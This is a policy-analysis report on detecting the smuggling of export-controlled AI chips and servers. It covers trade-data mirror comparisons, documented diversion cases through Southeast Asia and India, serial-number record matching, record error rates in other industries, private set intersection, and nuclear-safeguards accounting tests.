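Economists have compared trading partners' figures since at least the 1960s, when Jagdish Bhagwati used the method to study importers in Turkey who understated the value of their goods. Its modern form comes largely from Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei's *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004), which compared Hong Kong's reported exports to China with China's reported imports from Hong Kong, product by product.

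Fisman and Wei found that the gap between reported exports to China and China's reported imports was larger for products with higher Chinese taxes. Each additional percentage point of tax was associated with about 3% more evasion. The gap was also larger when closely related products had lower taxes, which suggests that importers were misreporting their goods as lower-taxed products.

This method can provide evidence of cheating even when part of the gap is unexplained. Freight costs and late arrivals create differences for all kinds of goods, but there's no obvious reason for those differences to grow with the tax rate. A gap that grows with the tax rate, and so with the incentive to cheat, is much better evidence than a large gap alone.

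In May 2023, the Financial Times used a similar comparison to examine possible evasion of sanctions on Russia. It looked at about $2 billion of European Union exports to Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia, all in categories that the EU controls because the goods have both military and civilian uses. Only about half of these exports seemed to reach the three countries. Goods traveling by road to Central Asia often cross Russia, where they could easily be diverted. Differences in timing and classification must explain some of the gap, but they are very unlikely to explain all of it.

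The same test is difficult to apply to AI chips because restricted and unrestricted products share tariff codes. An analyst would check whether gaps grew after the October 2022 controls for the restricted chips but not for similar unrestricted products. Under 8471.50, however, a missing AI server looks the same as a missing office server, and a country's trade in ordinary servers may be large enough to obscure several hundred AI servers a year.

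Mirror data can also miss the typical smuggling route. It works best when goods disappear between two borders, as many of the EU exports seem to have done. But a front company of the kind that Grunewald and Aird describe takes legal delivery first, so the records of the original sale match. If it then smuggles the servers into China without declaring them in either country, both countries record zero, and those records match too. A mismatch appears only if someone declares the servers on one side of the border but not the other.

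For this kind of diversion, comparing a country's imports with what it can plausibly use may be more useful. If a country has imported 10,000 AI servers, exported 1,000, and has data centers with enough power for 4,000, an auditor should ask about the other 5,000. Some may be in storage while their owners wait for a building to open. In its guidance, BIS suggests that exporters make a similar check on individual sales by asking whether the receiving data center has the power, cooling and space to run the servers.

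### Shipments from Southeast Asia and India to China

Records of individual shipments can reveal more than national totals. Trade data companies sell these records for some countries, often with the names of the seller and buyer and a free-text description of the goods. The description may include a model number, which distinguishes the chip from other goods under the same tariff code.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, which would be about 335 chips at $40,000 each. The same study used Chinese government records to find 56 restricted chips that universities and research institutes had bought for $1.7 million, or roughly $30,000 each.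 At that price, the shipments would contain about 440 chips. The true number may be lower, because a server's declared value includes its other parts.

C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the diversion, since it counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly and would have missed a shipment labelled "computer parts". The records also show only declared trade. A group that relies on available trade data will find more cases in countries where that data is easier to get, so the three countries on the list may not be the three biggest routes.

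Still, 50 exporters' declarations described restricted chips openly enough for outsiders to recognize them. A customs service with the full records and a list of restricted model numbers could presumably run this search every day. The shipments totaled $13.4 million, which is tiny compared with legal trade in the region. According to C4ADS, a single Singaporean company, Megaspeed, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. A difference of $13.4 million would not be noticeable in national trade figures, and researchers found the shipments only because they could read the records individually.

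### Dell servers sent through India to Russia

A larger case also depended on product descriptions. In October 2024, Bloomberg reported that Shreya Life Sciences, a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai, had exported 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers, worth about $300 million, to Russia between April and August that year. Bloomberg traced the route back to Malaysia, from which servers of the same model had gone to India.

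The declared value averaged $270,000 per server, almost the same as the average value of a shipment in the C4ADS study. Each XE9680 holds eight AI chips, from Nvidia or another maker, so the 1,111 servers could have contained up to 8,888 chips. The company's exports over five months were worth about 22 times as much as all 50 shipments C4ADS found combined.

In this case the exporter does not seem to have hidden what it was selling. India doesn't apply American or European sanctions on Russia, so an Indian company had less reason to lie to Indian customs about the product or the destination. Anyone who searched the Indian records for that model number would have seen that the exports conflicted with US export rules. The seller was another clue, since a drug company has no obvious need for a thousand AI servers.

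An auditor tracing the servers would compare the number shipped from Malaysia to India with the number shipped from India to Russia. If 1,300 arrived in India and 1,111 left, 189 might still be there. If only 900 arrived, at least 211 must have come from another country or from older stock. The dates also matter, because servers that reached India in March could have left in April.

Even if the two totals were identical, Dell would have to compare serial numbers to prove that the same servers made both journeys. It could check the serial numbers of the servers it sold against those on the machines in Russia, or against the packing lists if Shreya recorded them there.

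## Matching the records and separating errors from real gaps

The serial numbers of servers in two countries are hard to compare because the lists contain typing errors, late entries and parts that have since been replaced. A missing chip looks much like a mistyped one, so an auditor has to clear up the ordinary errors before deciding which chips to look for.

### A matching procedure

Suppose a vendor has shipped 10,000 AI chip modules and an auditor wants to find all of them in the buyers' inventories. The auditor could work through seven steps:

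1. Standardize the formats. Remove spaces and hyphens, write all dates the same way, and use one name for each model and company. Spreadsheets often cause trouble here, because they drop leading zeros and can turn a 13-digit serial into 1.32092E+12, which loses the last seven digits.
2. Check that each serial is valid. It should have the right length, fall in a range that the maker has issued, and pass the check-digit test if it has a check digit. Set invalid serials aside for correction.
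3. Match identical serials. Run the comparison in both directions, to find chips that only the vendor lists and chips that only a buyer lists.
4. Use the parent–child table to match buyers' server serials with the modules inside.
5. Match what is left by quantity, date, model and the companies involved.
6. Give each remaining mismatch a reason code, such as "typing error" or "in transit", and get evidence for it.
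7. Send anything still unexplained to an investigator, who can ask to see the chip.

The results might look like this, with made-up figures:

| Step | Modules matched or explained | Modules left |
|---|---:|---:|
| Start | | 10,000 |
| Identical serials | 9,300 | 700 |
| Parent–child table | 560 | 140 |
| Quantity, date, model and companies | 96 | 44 |
| Reason codes | 36 | 8 |

The last eight modules could well be a single server. The auditor should also record which step produced each match, because an identical serial is good evidence that the module arrived, while a match on quantity and date shows only that a shipment of the right size did.

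A check digit is an extra digit that software calculates from the rest of the number. Payment cards use the Luhn method, which doubles every other digit starting with the rightmost, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The check digit brings the total to a multiple of ten. For 48215 the total is 22, so the check digit is 8 and the full number is 482158. If a clerk types 482758, the total including the check digit is 36, so the software can reject the number immediately. The method catches any error in a single digit and most swaps of neighboring digits. It doesn't prevent forgery, since anyone can calculate a valid check digit.

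Correcting errors is harder when serials have no check digit, because makers often number their products in sequence. If a vendor shipped a module ending in 452 and the buyer lists one ending in 451, the buyer may have mistyped the number, or may really have module 451, which the vendor sold to somebody else. Letting software treat similar serials as the same would therefore be risky. With a Luhn check digit, no two valid serials differ by only one digit, so one mistyped digit can't turn a valid serial into another valid one. A registry could add its own check digit to serials that lack one.

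For the reason codes, an auditor could borrow from the drug industry. Cardinal Health's *Interoperability Data Exchange Errors & Exception Handling* (2020) describes how the company, a large US drug distributor, classified the problems it found while testing electronic tracing of medicines. Several of its categories would also work for AI chips:

| Reason | Example for AI chips | Evidence needed |
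|---|---|---|
| Goods arrived before the data | Servers are in the data center, but the shipping notice hasn't come | The notice |
| Events out of order | The vendor's file has a chip leaving two days before its final test | The original logs from both sites |
| Serial breaks the numbering rules | The serial has 12 digits instead of 13 | A new scan of the label |
| Item in the wrong container | The table puts a module in one server, but it is in another | A scan of both servers |

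The most common problem in Cardinal Health's sample was goods arriving before their data, which accounted for 114 of 507 logged data files. The true share was probably lower, because staff logged a successful file only if the sender had asked for confirmation.

Each code also needs a deadline, or a dishonest owner could describe a missing chip as "in transit" for years. Drug companies often take two to seven days to resolve a data problem, according to a meeting summary by PDG (2025), the industry body that coordinates US drug tracing. AI servers cross more borders and may need longer, but a chip whose paperwork is still late after two months should be checked further.

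### Matching shipments that have no serial numbers

Import declarations and many distributors' records don't contain serial numbers, so the auditor has to judge whether two entries describe the same shipment from details that may be wrong or incomplete. Statisticians call this probabilistic record linkage. The standard method comes from a 1969 paper by Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, and it gives each pair of records a score, or weight, based on two probabilities for every field:

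- *m* is the probability that the field agrees if the records describe the same shipment.
- *u* is the probability that it agrees if they describe different shipments.

*weight if the field agrees = log₂(m ÷ u)*

*weight if the field disagrees = log₂((1 − m) ÷ (1 − u))*

The weight for the pair is the sum of its field weights. Each additional point doubles the odds that the records belong together.

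Here is one pair, with invented companies and probabilities. The dates count as agreeing if the goods arrived within 14 days of leaving.

| Field | Vendor's shipping record | Import declaration | *m* | *u* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model | H100 server | H100 server | 0.98 | 0.25 | +2.0 |
| Quantity | 40 | 40 | 0.90 | 0.05 | +4.2 |
| Date | Left March 3 | Arrived March 9 | 0.95 | 0.10 | +3.2 |
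| Country | Malaysia | Malaysia | 0.97 | 0.20 | +2.3 |
| Buyer | Northgate Cloud | NGC Holdings | 0.80 | 0.02 | −2.3 |
| **Total** | | | | | **+9.4** |

A weight of 9.4 means this pattern is about 660 times more likely if the two records describe the same shipment than if they don't. The probability of a match also depends on what share of the possible pairs are true matches. If the vendor has 1,000 shipments and customs has 1,000 declarations, there are a million possible pairs and at most 1,000 true matches, so the odds start at about 1 to 999. Multiplying those odds by 660 gives a probability of only about 40%. If the buyer's name had also agreed, the weight would have been 17.0 and the probability above 99%.

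This case therefore depends on the company name, and company names are often inconsistent. Gupta notes that a chip maker's customers may have several aliases, subsidiaries or spellings. Looking up whether NGC Holdings owns Northgate Cloud would take a few minutes, and checking every buyer's ownership in the first step would make later matching much more reliable.

Fellegi and Sunter use two cutoffs. Software accepts pairs that score above the upper cutoff, rejects pairs that score below the lower one, and sends the rest to a person. In this example, an auditor who wanted to accept pairs with at least a 99% probability of matching and reject those below 1% would set the cutoffs at about 16.6 and 3.3, so a person would review the pair described above. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) explains that Fellegi and Sunter proved their rule sends as few pairs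 as possible to human reviewers for any chosen rates of false matches and missed matches.

The auditor can estimate *m* and *u* from pairs already known to match or not match. *Improved assessment of the accuracy of record linkage* (2020) does this by counting how often each field agrees among matched pairs and among unmatched ones. For AI chips, these pairs would come from shipments already matched by serial number. The paper's method then links the highest-scoring pair, removes every other pair that contains either record, and repeats until no remaining pair is above the cutoff. This prevents one import declaration from accounting for two shipments.

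Adding the weights assumes that the fields are independent among matching pairs of records and among non-matching pairs. Fellegi and Sunter made this assumption when estimating the probabilities, according to *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020). The assumption often fails for trade records. A company with one data center imports everything into the same country, so agreement on both buyer and country partly counts the same fact twice. The calculated probability of a match would then be too high.

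Deliberate deception is a bigger problem, because the method estimates how often honest people make mistakes. A false record will get a high score if a smuggler copies the quantity, date and model from a real invoice. It is best to treat high-scoring matches as provisional and to reopen them if one of the chips turns up elsewhere.

### What serial numbers can reveal

Serial numbers also make it possible to check a single chip's history for contradictions:

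| Test | Suspicious result | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | Two owners list the same chip on the same day | The seller never closed the old entry |
| Impossible sequences | A chip enters service after its owner reported destroying it | The owner reported the wrong chip |
| Numbers never issued | The vendor has no record of making the chip | A typing error, or a gap in the vendor's list |
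| Sudden silence | A customer's chips all stop contacting the vendor's software | The customer disconnected them from the internet |

Innocent causes are common enough to matter. *Afghan National Security Forces* (2014), an audit by SIGAR, the US government's watchdog for Afghan reconstruction, reported that two different American weapons sent to Afghanistan had the same serial number, 178203, so neither entry was false. The US Defense Department inspector general's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) reported that Ukraine's armed forces at first listed 421 American weapons and other sensitive items as lost, destroyed or used up, then found them on hand in a later inventory.

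A lack of contact from a customer is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on how often the vendor should expect to hear from them. At CNAS's guess of 5% failures a year, a customer with 1,000 chips should need about 25 replacements in six months. If failures are independent, the chance of needing none is practically zero. A customer with 40 chips should need about one, and has a 37% chance of needing none. Even the larger customer may have a reason for making no claims, such as a stock of spares. A change in how often a customer makes contact is more informative than a low number of contacts, especially if warranty claims and software contact stop in the same month.

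With totals alone, an auditor can check whether a vendor shipped more chips than it made or a buyer has fewer than it bought, but can't identify the missing chips. A mistyped serial doesn't change the total, however, so it is worth counting the machines before investigating individual serials. If a buyer received 100 servers and has 100, one unmatched serial is probably a typing error or a replacement. If the buyer has 99, the unmatched serial probably belongs to a missing machine.

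### How often records are wrong

AI chip records don't seem to have a widely cited error rate. Gupta reports that 90% of the leaders in a survey by Model N, Gupta's employer, were concerned about the quality of their revenue data, but that figure doesn't measure how often the data were wrong. A server maker could measure the error rate in its own records fairly cheaply by scanning modules in its warehouse and comparing their serial numbers with its files. If one serial number in a thousand were wrong, 10,000 scans would find about ten errors, which is enough for a rough estimate.

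Until someone publishes such a figure, the best evidence comes from other fields. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) combined results from dozens of papers published between 1978 and 2008. When one person typed the data, 0.29% of fields were wrong. The rate fell to 0.14% when two people typed the data independently and someone resolved the differences. Error rates may be higher for long codes. *Incorporating Scannable Forms into Immunization Data Collection Processes* compared vaccination records and found that two of 200 typed lot numbers, or 1%, disagreed with the paper forms.

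Scanning bar codes should cause fewer errors because nobody has to read or type the number. In *Local Validation of a National Orthopaedic Registry*, Gibbons, Mirdad and colleagues (2024) checked 200 records of hip and knee replacements at an Irish hospital and found that 28% had errors in their handwritten or typed lists of implant parts. They also cite a 2022 study in which scanning the parts' bar codes during surgery eliminated recording errors. The 28% is not comparable with Garza's figures, since any discrepancy in a list of several parts counted as an error. Still, the two studies are strong evidence for scanning AI modules wherever possible.

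Scanning doesn't help if the bar code is wrong. DoD OIG's *The DoD Should Analyze the Use of Barcode Scanners for Conducting Inventories* (2024) reports at least 12 cases in which one scan of equipment bound for Ukraine returned ten serial numbers. Some labels had worn off, and the serial numbers on some containers didn't match those on the weapons inside. AI servers are kept in cleaner places than missiles, but a warehouse could still easily put a module in the wrong box.

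#### Prescription drugs

US prescription drugs are probably the closest civilian comparison. The 2013 Drug Supply Chain Security Act requires most packages to carry a serial number and companies to pass on electronic records when they sell them. In August 2023, a few months before the original deadline, the head of a software company said 10% of the data the company received from customers contained errors, according to RAPS's *Experts worried about exceptions process handling*.

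The data seem to have improved since. PDG cites a trade association's estimate that bad or missing data could disrupt about 9% of order lines in February 2025 and 2.5% in June. *Most distributors met DSCSA requirements by August deadline* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports a survey of distributors that June in which the median accuracy for individual items was 98.5%. These figures measure different things and come from the industry, so they are better evidence that the data improved than of how much.

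Cardinal Health's pilot gives a more direct measurement. Staff scanned 37,146 bar codes on pallets, cases and individual packages and found 482 mismatches (1.3%) with the electronic records. The rate was 0.5% for pallets, 1.9% for cases and 0.9% for individual packages. In 170 of these mismatches, a package was in a different case from the one recorded, which is the same kind of error as an AI module listed in the wrong server. Nearly all the scans took place at one company that repackages drugs, so other companies could have much higher or lower rates.

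Records also seem to get less complete further from the factory. In June 2025, PDG found that 64% of distributors routinely received complete serial data from at least 80% of their suppliers. Among pharmacies, the figure was 39%, according to a later summary by PDG (2025). Each survey had only about 30 responses, and pharmacies had a later deadline. But AI chips could easily follow the same pattern, with good records at Nvidia and poor ones at a small reseller.

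#### Military equipment

Military registers show that records can be very poor when different organizations keep them under difficult conditions. SIGAR compared a database of weapons leaving the United States with one of weapons arriving in Afghanistan. The two databases weren't linked, and staff entered much of the data by hand. Of the 474,823 serials in the arrivals database, 43% had missing information or duplicate entries. That figure includes records with blank fields such as shipping dates, so the share of wrong serials was presumably much lower.

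SIGAR also found 14,822 serials in the arrivals database that should have had a matching shipping record but didn't. After SIGAR pointed this out, officials reduced the number by 92%, to 1,136, so most of the original mismatches were problems with the data. The Afghan army's own records were worse. Auditors copied the serials from 44 weapons at its central depot and found only 23 of them in its inventory system.

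Results in Ukraine were more encouraging. DoD OIG found that the share of specially monitored equipment with overdue inventories fell from 60% in June 2023 to 12% in May 2024, after Ukraine's forces began sending quarterly reports with serial numbers. The main weakness was equipment that other countries had passed on. Inventory data was missing for 30% of it, partly because no agreement required anyone to notify the American offices involved about each transfer. A chip registry that started with U.S. exports would have the same problem with resales abroad.

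Keeping records up to date also takes staff. The Pentagon had records for 69% of the specially monitored weapons in Israel before the war in Gaza, but only 44% in November 2024, according to Defense News' *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025). Investigators blamed staff shortages and wartime conditions. None of these military figures is an error rate for serial numbers, but they suggest that a new chip registry is likely to be missing plenty of data in its first few years.

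### Why most mismatches will be false alarms

Even a very accurate registry would produce more innocent mismatches than real ones. Suppose it covers a million chips, each with four records: the vendor's, the server maker's, the exporter's and the owner's. If each record has a 0.1% chance of containing an error, the number of chips with at least one error is:

*1,000,000 × (1 − 0.999⁴) ≈ 4,000*

Suppose smugglers have diverted 500 of the million chips, and each one also causes a mismatch. Innocent mismatches would outnumber the diverted chips eight to one, so an investigator who picked a flagged chip at random would have an 11% chance of finding a diverted one.

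A second pass would greatly increase the share of flagged chips that were actually diverted. Staff could rescan labels, ask for late documents and look up repairs in the vendor's files. If this cleared 95% of the errors, 200 false mismatches would remain alongside the 500 diverted chips, so 71% of the flagged chips would be diverted ones. If it cleared only 92%, as in Afghanistan, the figure would be about 61%.

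The result depends heavily on the error rate, however. The table repeats the calculation with the rates for data that one person typed and for Cardinal Health's drug packages, cases and pallets:

| Chance of an error in each record | Innocent mismatches | Diverted share of flagged chips | Innocent mismatches after second pass | Diverted share after second pass |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 4,000 | 11% | 200 | 71% |
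| 0.29% | 11,550 | 4% | 580 | 46% |
| 1.3% | 51,000 | 1% | 2,550 | 16% |

If each chip took an hour, the second pass would need about two full-time employees for a year at the lowest error rate and about 25 at the highest. By comparison, CNAS estimates 33 staff for a whole registry program. Requiring companies to scan bar codes would probably cost less than hiring people to correct typing errors.

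The calculation is optimistic in two ways. Some diverted chips won't cause a mismatch, because a front company can keep perfect records of chips it no longer has. If only 100 of the 500 diverted chips caused a mismatch, they would make up at best 33% of the chips still flagged after the second pass, instead of 71%. The second pass may also clear some diverted chips by mistake, for instance if an owner supplies a false repair record. If it wrongly cleared 100 of the 500, investigators would find 400 diverted chips among the 600 still flagged and have no way of knowing they had missed the other 100.

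Instead of picking chips at random, investigators can sort the mismatches by company. Suppose 100 distributors handle 10,000 chips each, so that each has about 40 innocent mismatches. If 500 diverted chips all went through one distributor, it would have about 540 mismatches and stand out. If the smugglers spread them evenly across all 100, each distributor would have about 45, which wouldn't stand out. Small clusters are weaker evidence of diversion, because one wrong server serial number can produce eight mismatched modules.

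### Comparing lists without revealing them

Some of the best tests require data from companies that don't want to share it. Two rival cloud companies could exchange inventories to check whether any individual chip appears in both, but each would then learn how many chips the other has, and perhaps which models.

They might try to protect the lists by exchanging hashes of the serials. As with TSMC's die numbers, this gives weak protection because serials are easy to guess. A 13-digit number has 10 trillion possible values, and a fast graphics card can calculate roughly 10 billion simple hashes per second. With one card, a company could hash every possible serial in about 17 minutes and look up each hash on the other company's list. Real serials follow patterns, so the search would usually be shorter.

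Adding a different secret random number to each serial would protect TSMC's list, but the two companies would then get different codes for the same chip and find no matches. If they used the same secret number, the codes would match, but each company could use it to guess the other's serials.

A better method is private set intersection, which lets two parties find the entries they have in common without showing each other the rest. In one version, companies A and B do the following:

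1. Both use the same hash function to turn each serial into a large number.
2. A raises each of its numbers to a secret power, keeps only the remainder after dividing by a very large prime number, and sends the results to B. B does the same with its own list and a different secret power.
3. Each company raises the numbers it has received to its own secret power, again keeping the remainder. B sends its results back to A.
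4. A compares the two lists. A serial that both companies hold produces the same final number, because the order of the two powers doesn't matter.

For example, suppose the prime is 23, a serial becomes 6, A's secret power is 3 and B's is 5. A calculates 6³ = 216, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23, and B then calculates 9⁵, which leaves 8. For the same serial in B's records, B calculates 6⁵, which leaves 2, and A then calculates 2³ = 8. Both results are 8, so A knows that the serials match.

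B can't test guesses against A's list, because that would require A's secret power. Ordinary computers have no known practical way to work out that power from the numbers A sends when the prime is hundreds of digits long. If B returns A's numbers in the original order, A learns which of its chips are also on B's list, but if B shuffles them, A learns only how many there are. Either way, each company learns the length of the other's list unless they add dummy entries.

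When a vendor and a buyer compare lists, the suspicious entries are the ones that don't match, since the buyer should have everything the vendor delivered. Between two rival owners, any match is suspicious. A single mistyped digit makes a chip look missing from the buyer's list, so the vendor and buyer should standardize and validate their lists before they start. They can't use probabilistic matching on the unmatched entries without revealing some details of those shipments.

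A dishonest company could still add 50,000 guessed serials to its own list and learn which of them its rival has. To prevent this, the vendor could issue a digital signature with each chip, and the software could accept only serials with a valid signature. Companies could then list only chips whose signatures they had received, but these could include chips they had since sold.

If both companies trust BIS, they can send it their lists and let its staff compare them. Private set intersection would be most useful where no trusted party exists, for instance if the United States and China wanted to check for duplicate serial numbers under a treaty without exchanging complete inventories.

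## How large an unexplained difference can be tolerated

After an auditor has corrected typing errors, waited for late paperwork and looked up repairs, some chips will usually still be missing from the records. How many missing chips the auditor can accept depends partly on whether the records list individual chips or give only a total.

### Counting items and estimating totals

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, treats countable items such as fuel assemblies differently from "bulk" material such as powders and liquids. Its 2022 glossary says that for items, the difference between the books and the physical stock should be zero. Any other result indicates a problem to investigate, such as an accounting mistake. For bulk material, some difference is normal because nobody can measure large amounts of powder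 or liquid perfectly.

AI chips are items, but many records about them give only totals:

| Record | Type of accounting | What a difference of 50 chips means |
|---|---|---|
| Serial registry | Items | There are 50 particular chips to find |
| Packaging plant's own count | Items, if the plant logs each chip | Someone should explain all 50 |
| Outsider's production estimate | Total | Almost nothing, because the estimate could be wrong by thousands |
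| Two countries' customs totals | Total | It depends on how much the two totals usually differ |

A serial registry should have a tolerance of zero, meaning that every missing serial number stays on record as unresolved until someone explains it. An auditor can still reasonably look for 1,000 missing chips before a single missing one.

Each customs declaration gives a whole number of servers, but late arrivals and wrong tariff codes make the national totals inexact, much as imperfect scales do to the total at a nuclear plant. If the auditor can compare individual declarations, each missing server again needs its own explanation.

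### How nuclear inspectors decide when to raise an alarm

The nuclear term for an unexplained difference is material unaccounted for, or MUF:

*MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock*

This is essentially the same balance as for a packaging plant. Each of the four quantities has some measurement error, and inspectors combine these errors into a standard error for the whole balance, σMUF. This is how far from zero MUF would typically be if nothing were missing.

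The inspectors then choose a threshold. *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015) puts it at two to three standard errors. A lower threshold catches more thefts but produces more false alarms. According to the IAEA's 2001 glossary, inspectors usually set the false-alarm probability at 5% or less. The 2022 edition gives 1% as an example. In 2001 the agency counted a 90% chance of detecting a diversion as "high" and 20% as "low".

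Inspectors also need to know how large a loss they are trying to detect. The IAEA calls this a significant quantity, the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. It is based on what a bomb requires, so it stays the same however badly a plant measures its material.

At a large plant, the measurement error can be bigger than the significant quantity. Burr and colleagues mention a throughput of about 50 kilograms of plutonium a day, or 1,500 kilograms in 30 days. The IAEA's expected error for a plutonium reprocessing plant is 1%, which would be 15 kilograms, or nearly two significant quantities. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the plant would have to lose about 44 kilograms before a single monthly balance had a 90% chance of detecting the loss. The 1% figure dates from the 1970s and modern instruments may do better, but errors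 of this size help explain why inspectors also rely on seals and cameras.

### A chip example

Suppose a government wants to check a chip company's totals but has no serial numbers. It estimates the company's output with a standard error of 1,800 chips, its shipments with one of 800, and its opening and closing stocks with one of 250 each. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the balance is:

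*√(1,800² + 800² + 250² + 250²) ≈ 2,000 chips*

Most of this comes from the output estimate. Perfect shipping data would reduce the total only to about 1,830, while halving the error in the output estimate would reduce it to about 1,250.

The government uses a one-sided test, which looks only for losses. For a 5% false-alarm rate, it multiplies the standard error by 1.645, which gives a threshold of 3,290 chips. If 5,000 chips are missing, the measured difference will average 5,000, but errors will move it up or down. The threshold is 1,710 chips, or 0.855 standard errors, below that average, so the government has about an 80% chance of detecting the loss.

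| Chips really missing | Chance of an alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate (threshold 3,290) | Chance of an alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate (threshold 4,650) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 26% | 9% |
| 5,000 | 80% | 57% |
| 8,000 | 99% | 95% |

Better data helps more than a different threshold. If the government could halve the standard error to 1,000 chips, its chance of detecting a loss of 2,000 chips would rise from 26% to 64%, with the same 5% false-alarm rate.

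Even a standard error of 2,000 is optimistic for an outsider. In the earlier example of a packaging plant, an error of one percentage point in die yield changed the estimated output by 9,500 chips. The government would have to know the yield to within about 0.2 percentage points to reduce that error to 1,800, and it would probably need to see the company's own test records to do so.

The percentages also depend on the errors following a normal distribution (a bell curve). Burr and colleagues argue that this is a reasonable assumption for nuclear plants because a balance combines many measurements. Errors in chip records are less likely to follow a normal distribution, because one late shipment can move thousands of chips from one quarter to the next. The government should remove such shipments from the balance one by one before applying the test.

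A dishonest company could also exploit the threshold. The IAEA describes "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for), in which a plant removes material and relies on measurement error to hide the loss. The plant doesn't have to falsify anything, and the worse its measurements are, the more it can take. It can also shrink the difference with entries that nobody verifies, such as material it claims to have thrown away. A chip company could similarly claim that missing chips were scrapped.

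If tolerances depended only on the errors in each company's own records, the companies with the worst records would get the largest tolerances. The IAEA limits this problem by comparing each plant's σMUF (the standard deviation of its material unaccounted for) with an international standard for that type of plant. A chip regulator could similarly set a standard for how accurate a distributor's or packaging plant's records should be.

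### Small losses that add up

A smuggler who knows the threshold can take fewer chips at a time. If the company in the example diverts 2,000 chips every quarter, each quarterly test has only a 26% chance of raising an alarm, and 16,000 chips are gone after two years. Burr and colleagues point out the same weakness in nuclear accounting, where single-period tests become less effective if a thief spreads the diversion over several periods.

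Over eight quarters, the separate tests would have a 91% chance of raising at least one alarm about the smuggler, but an honest company would also have a 34% chance of at least one false alarm. The government could reduce the false-alarm chance to 5% by raising the quarterly threshold to about 4,980 chips, but its chance of catching the smuggler would then fall to 43%.

It would do better to add the quarterly differences together, which the IAEA calls cumulative MUF. Losses add up in full, while independent errors partly cancel, so the standard error grows only with the square root of the number of quarters:

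| Quarters added together | Chips lost | Standard error | Threshold | Chance of an alarm |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 3,290 | 26% |
| 4 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 6,580 | 64% |
| 8 | 16,000 | 5,660 | 9,310 | 88% |

With the same 5% risk of a false alarm over two years, the cumulative test is about twice as likely to catch the smuggler as the separate tests.

The disadvantage is that if the government checks the total only once, after two years, most of the missing chips may be in use elsewhere by then. If it checks every quarter, there are more opportunities for a false alarm to occur by chance, so it needs a higher threshold. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy*, which compares tests of this kind for nuclear plants, explains that no procedure can be both the most sensitive and the fastest.

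A common compromise is Page's test. Each quarter the government adds the new difference to a running total and subtracts a fixed allowance, here 1,000 chips. If the total falls below zero, it starts again from zero. The government raises an alarm when the total passes a limit, here 5,000:

| Quarter | Unexplained difference | Running total |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,500 | 500 |
| 2 | 2,800 | 2,300 |
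| 3 | 900 | 2,200 |
| 4 | 3,100 | 4,300 |
| 5 | 2,600 | 5,900 (alarm) |

None of the five differences would have exceeded the quarterly threshold of 3,290. With these settings, an honest company would cause a false alarm about once every 17 years, and a steady loss of 2,000 chips a quarter would take between five and six quarters to detect on average. A test that checked each quarter separately, with the same false alarm rate, would take eight or nine.

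In cumulative tests, errors that always go in the same direction add up. If the government overestimates output by 1,000 chips every quarter, 8,000 chips will seem to be missing after two years even if the company has lost none. Repeating the estimate doesn't help, because it repeats the same mistake. To correct the estimate, the government needs an occasional exact count, such as one quarter of the plant's own chip-by-chip records.

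### Differences between a sender and a receiver

When nuclear material moves between two sites, both record the amount. The IAEA calls the gap between the two figures a shipper–receiver difference. In its example, the sender lists 100 kilograms in a drum and the receiver measures 95, a difference of 5 kilograms. Inspectors check whether the two sites' measurement errors could explain the gap, and the agency's glossary sets no fixed limit in kilograms. If the sender's standard error were 0.3 kilograms and the receiver's 0.4, the standard error of the difference would be 0.5, and a gap of 5 kilograms would be far too large for measurement error to explain.

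Inspectors also add up these differences over time, since a thief could take a little from every drum. A delivery of AI chips is simpler to check. If a vendor ships 800 modules and the buyer receives 799, measurement error can't explain the difference, and the vendor or the buyer should look for the missing module.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) uses fixed limits. Countries declare how much they trade of certain chemicals that have both civilian and military uses, and the organization compares each exporter's total for the year with the importer's. Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) explains that there are two kinds of discrepancy. Either one country declares an amount above the limit and the other declares nothing, or both declare the trade but their figures differ by more than the limit. OPCW's *Guidance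 for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists the limits:

| Group of chemicals | Limit |
|---|---:|
| Schedule 2A* | 1 kilogram |
| Schedule 2A | 100 kilograms |
| Schedule 2B | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes |

Schedule 3 chemicals have the largest civilian uses, so they also have the highest limit, 30 tonnes. The limits don't rise with the amount traded. Countries traded about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals in 2023 (OPCW, 2025), so 30 tonnes is about 0.005% of the total.

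Most of the larger transfers fail this test. In the declarations for 2023, 567 of the 807 transfers above the limits (70%) showed discrepancies. The Stimson Center gives almost the same rate for 2019, 581 out of 817. It is very unlikely that most of these chemicals went to weapons programs, because discrepancies have many innocent causes. The OPCW's guidance mentions countries that confuse kilograms with tonnes, or read "1,500" as one and a half. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January creates a discrepancy in both years.

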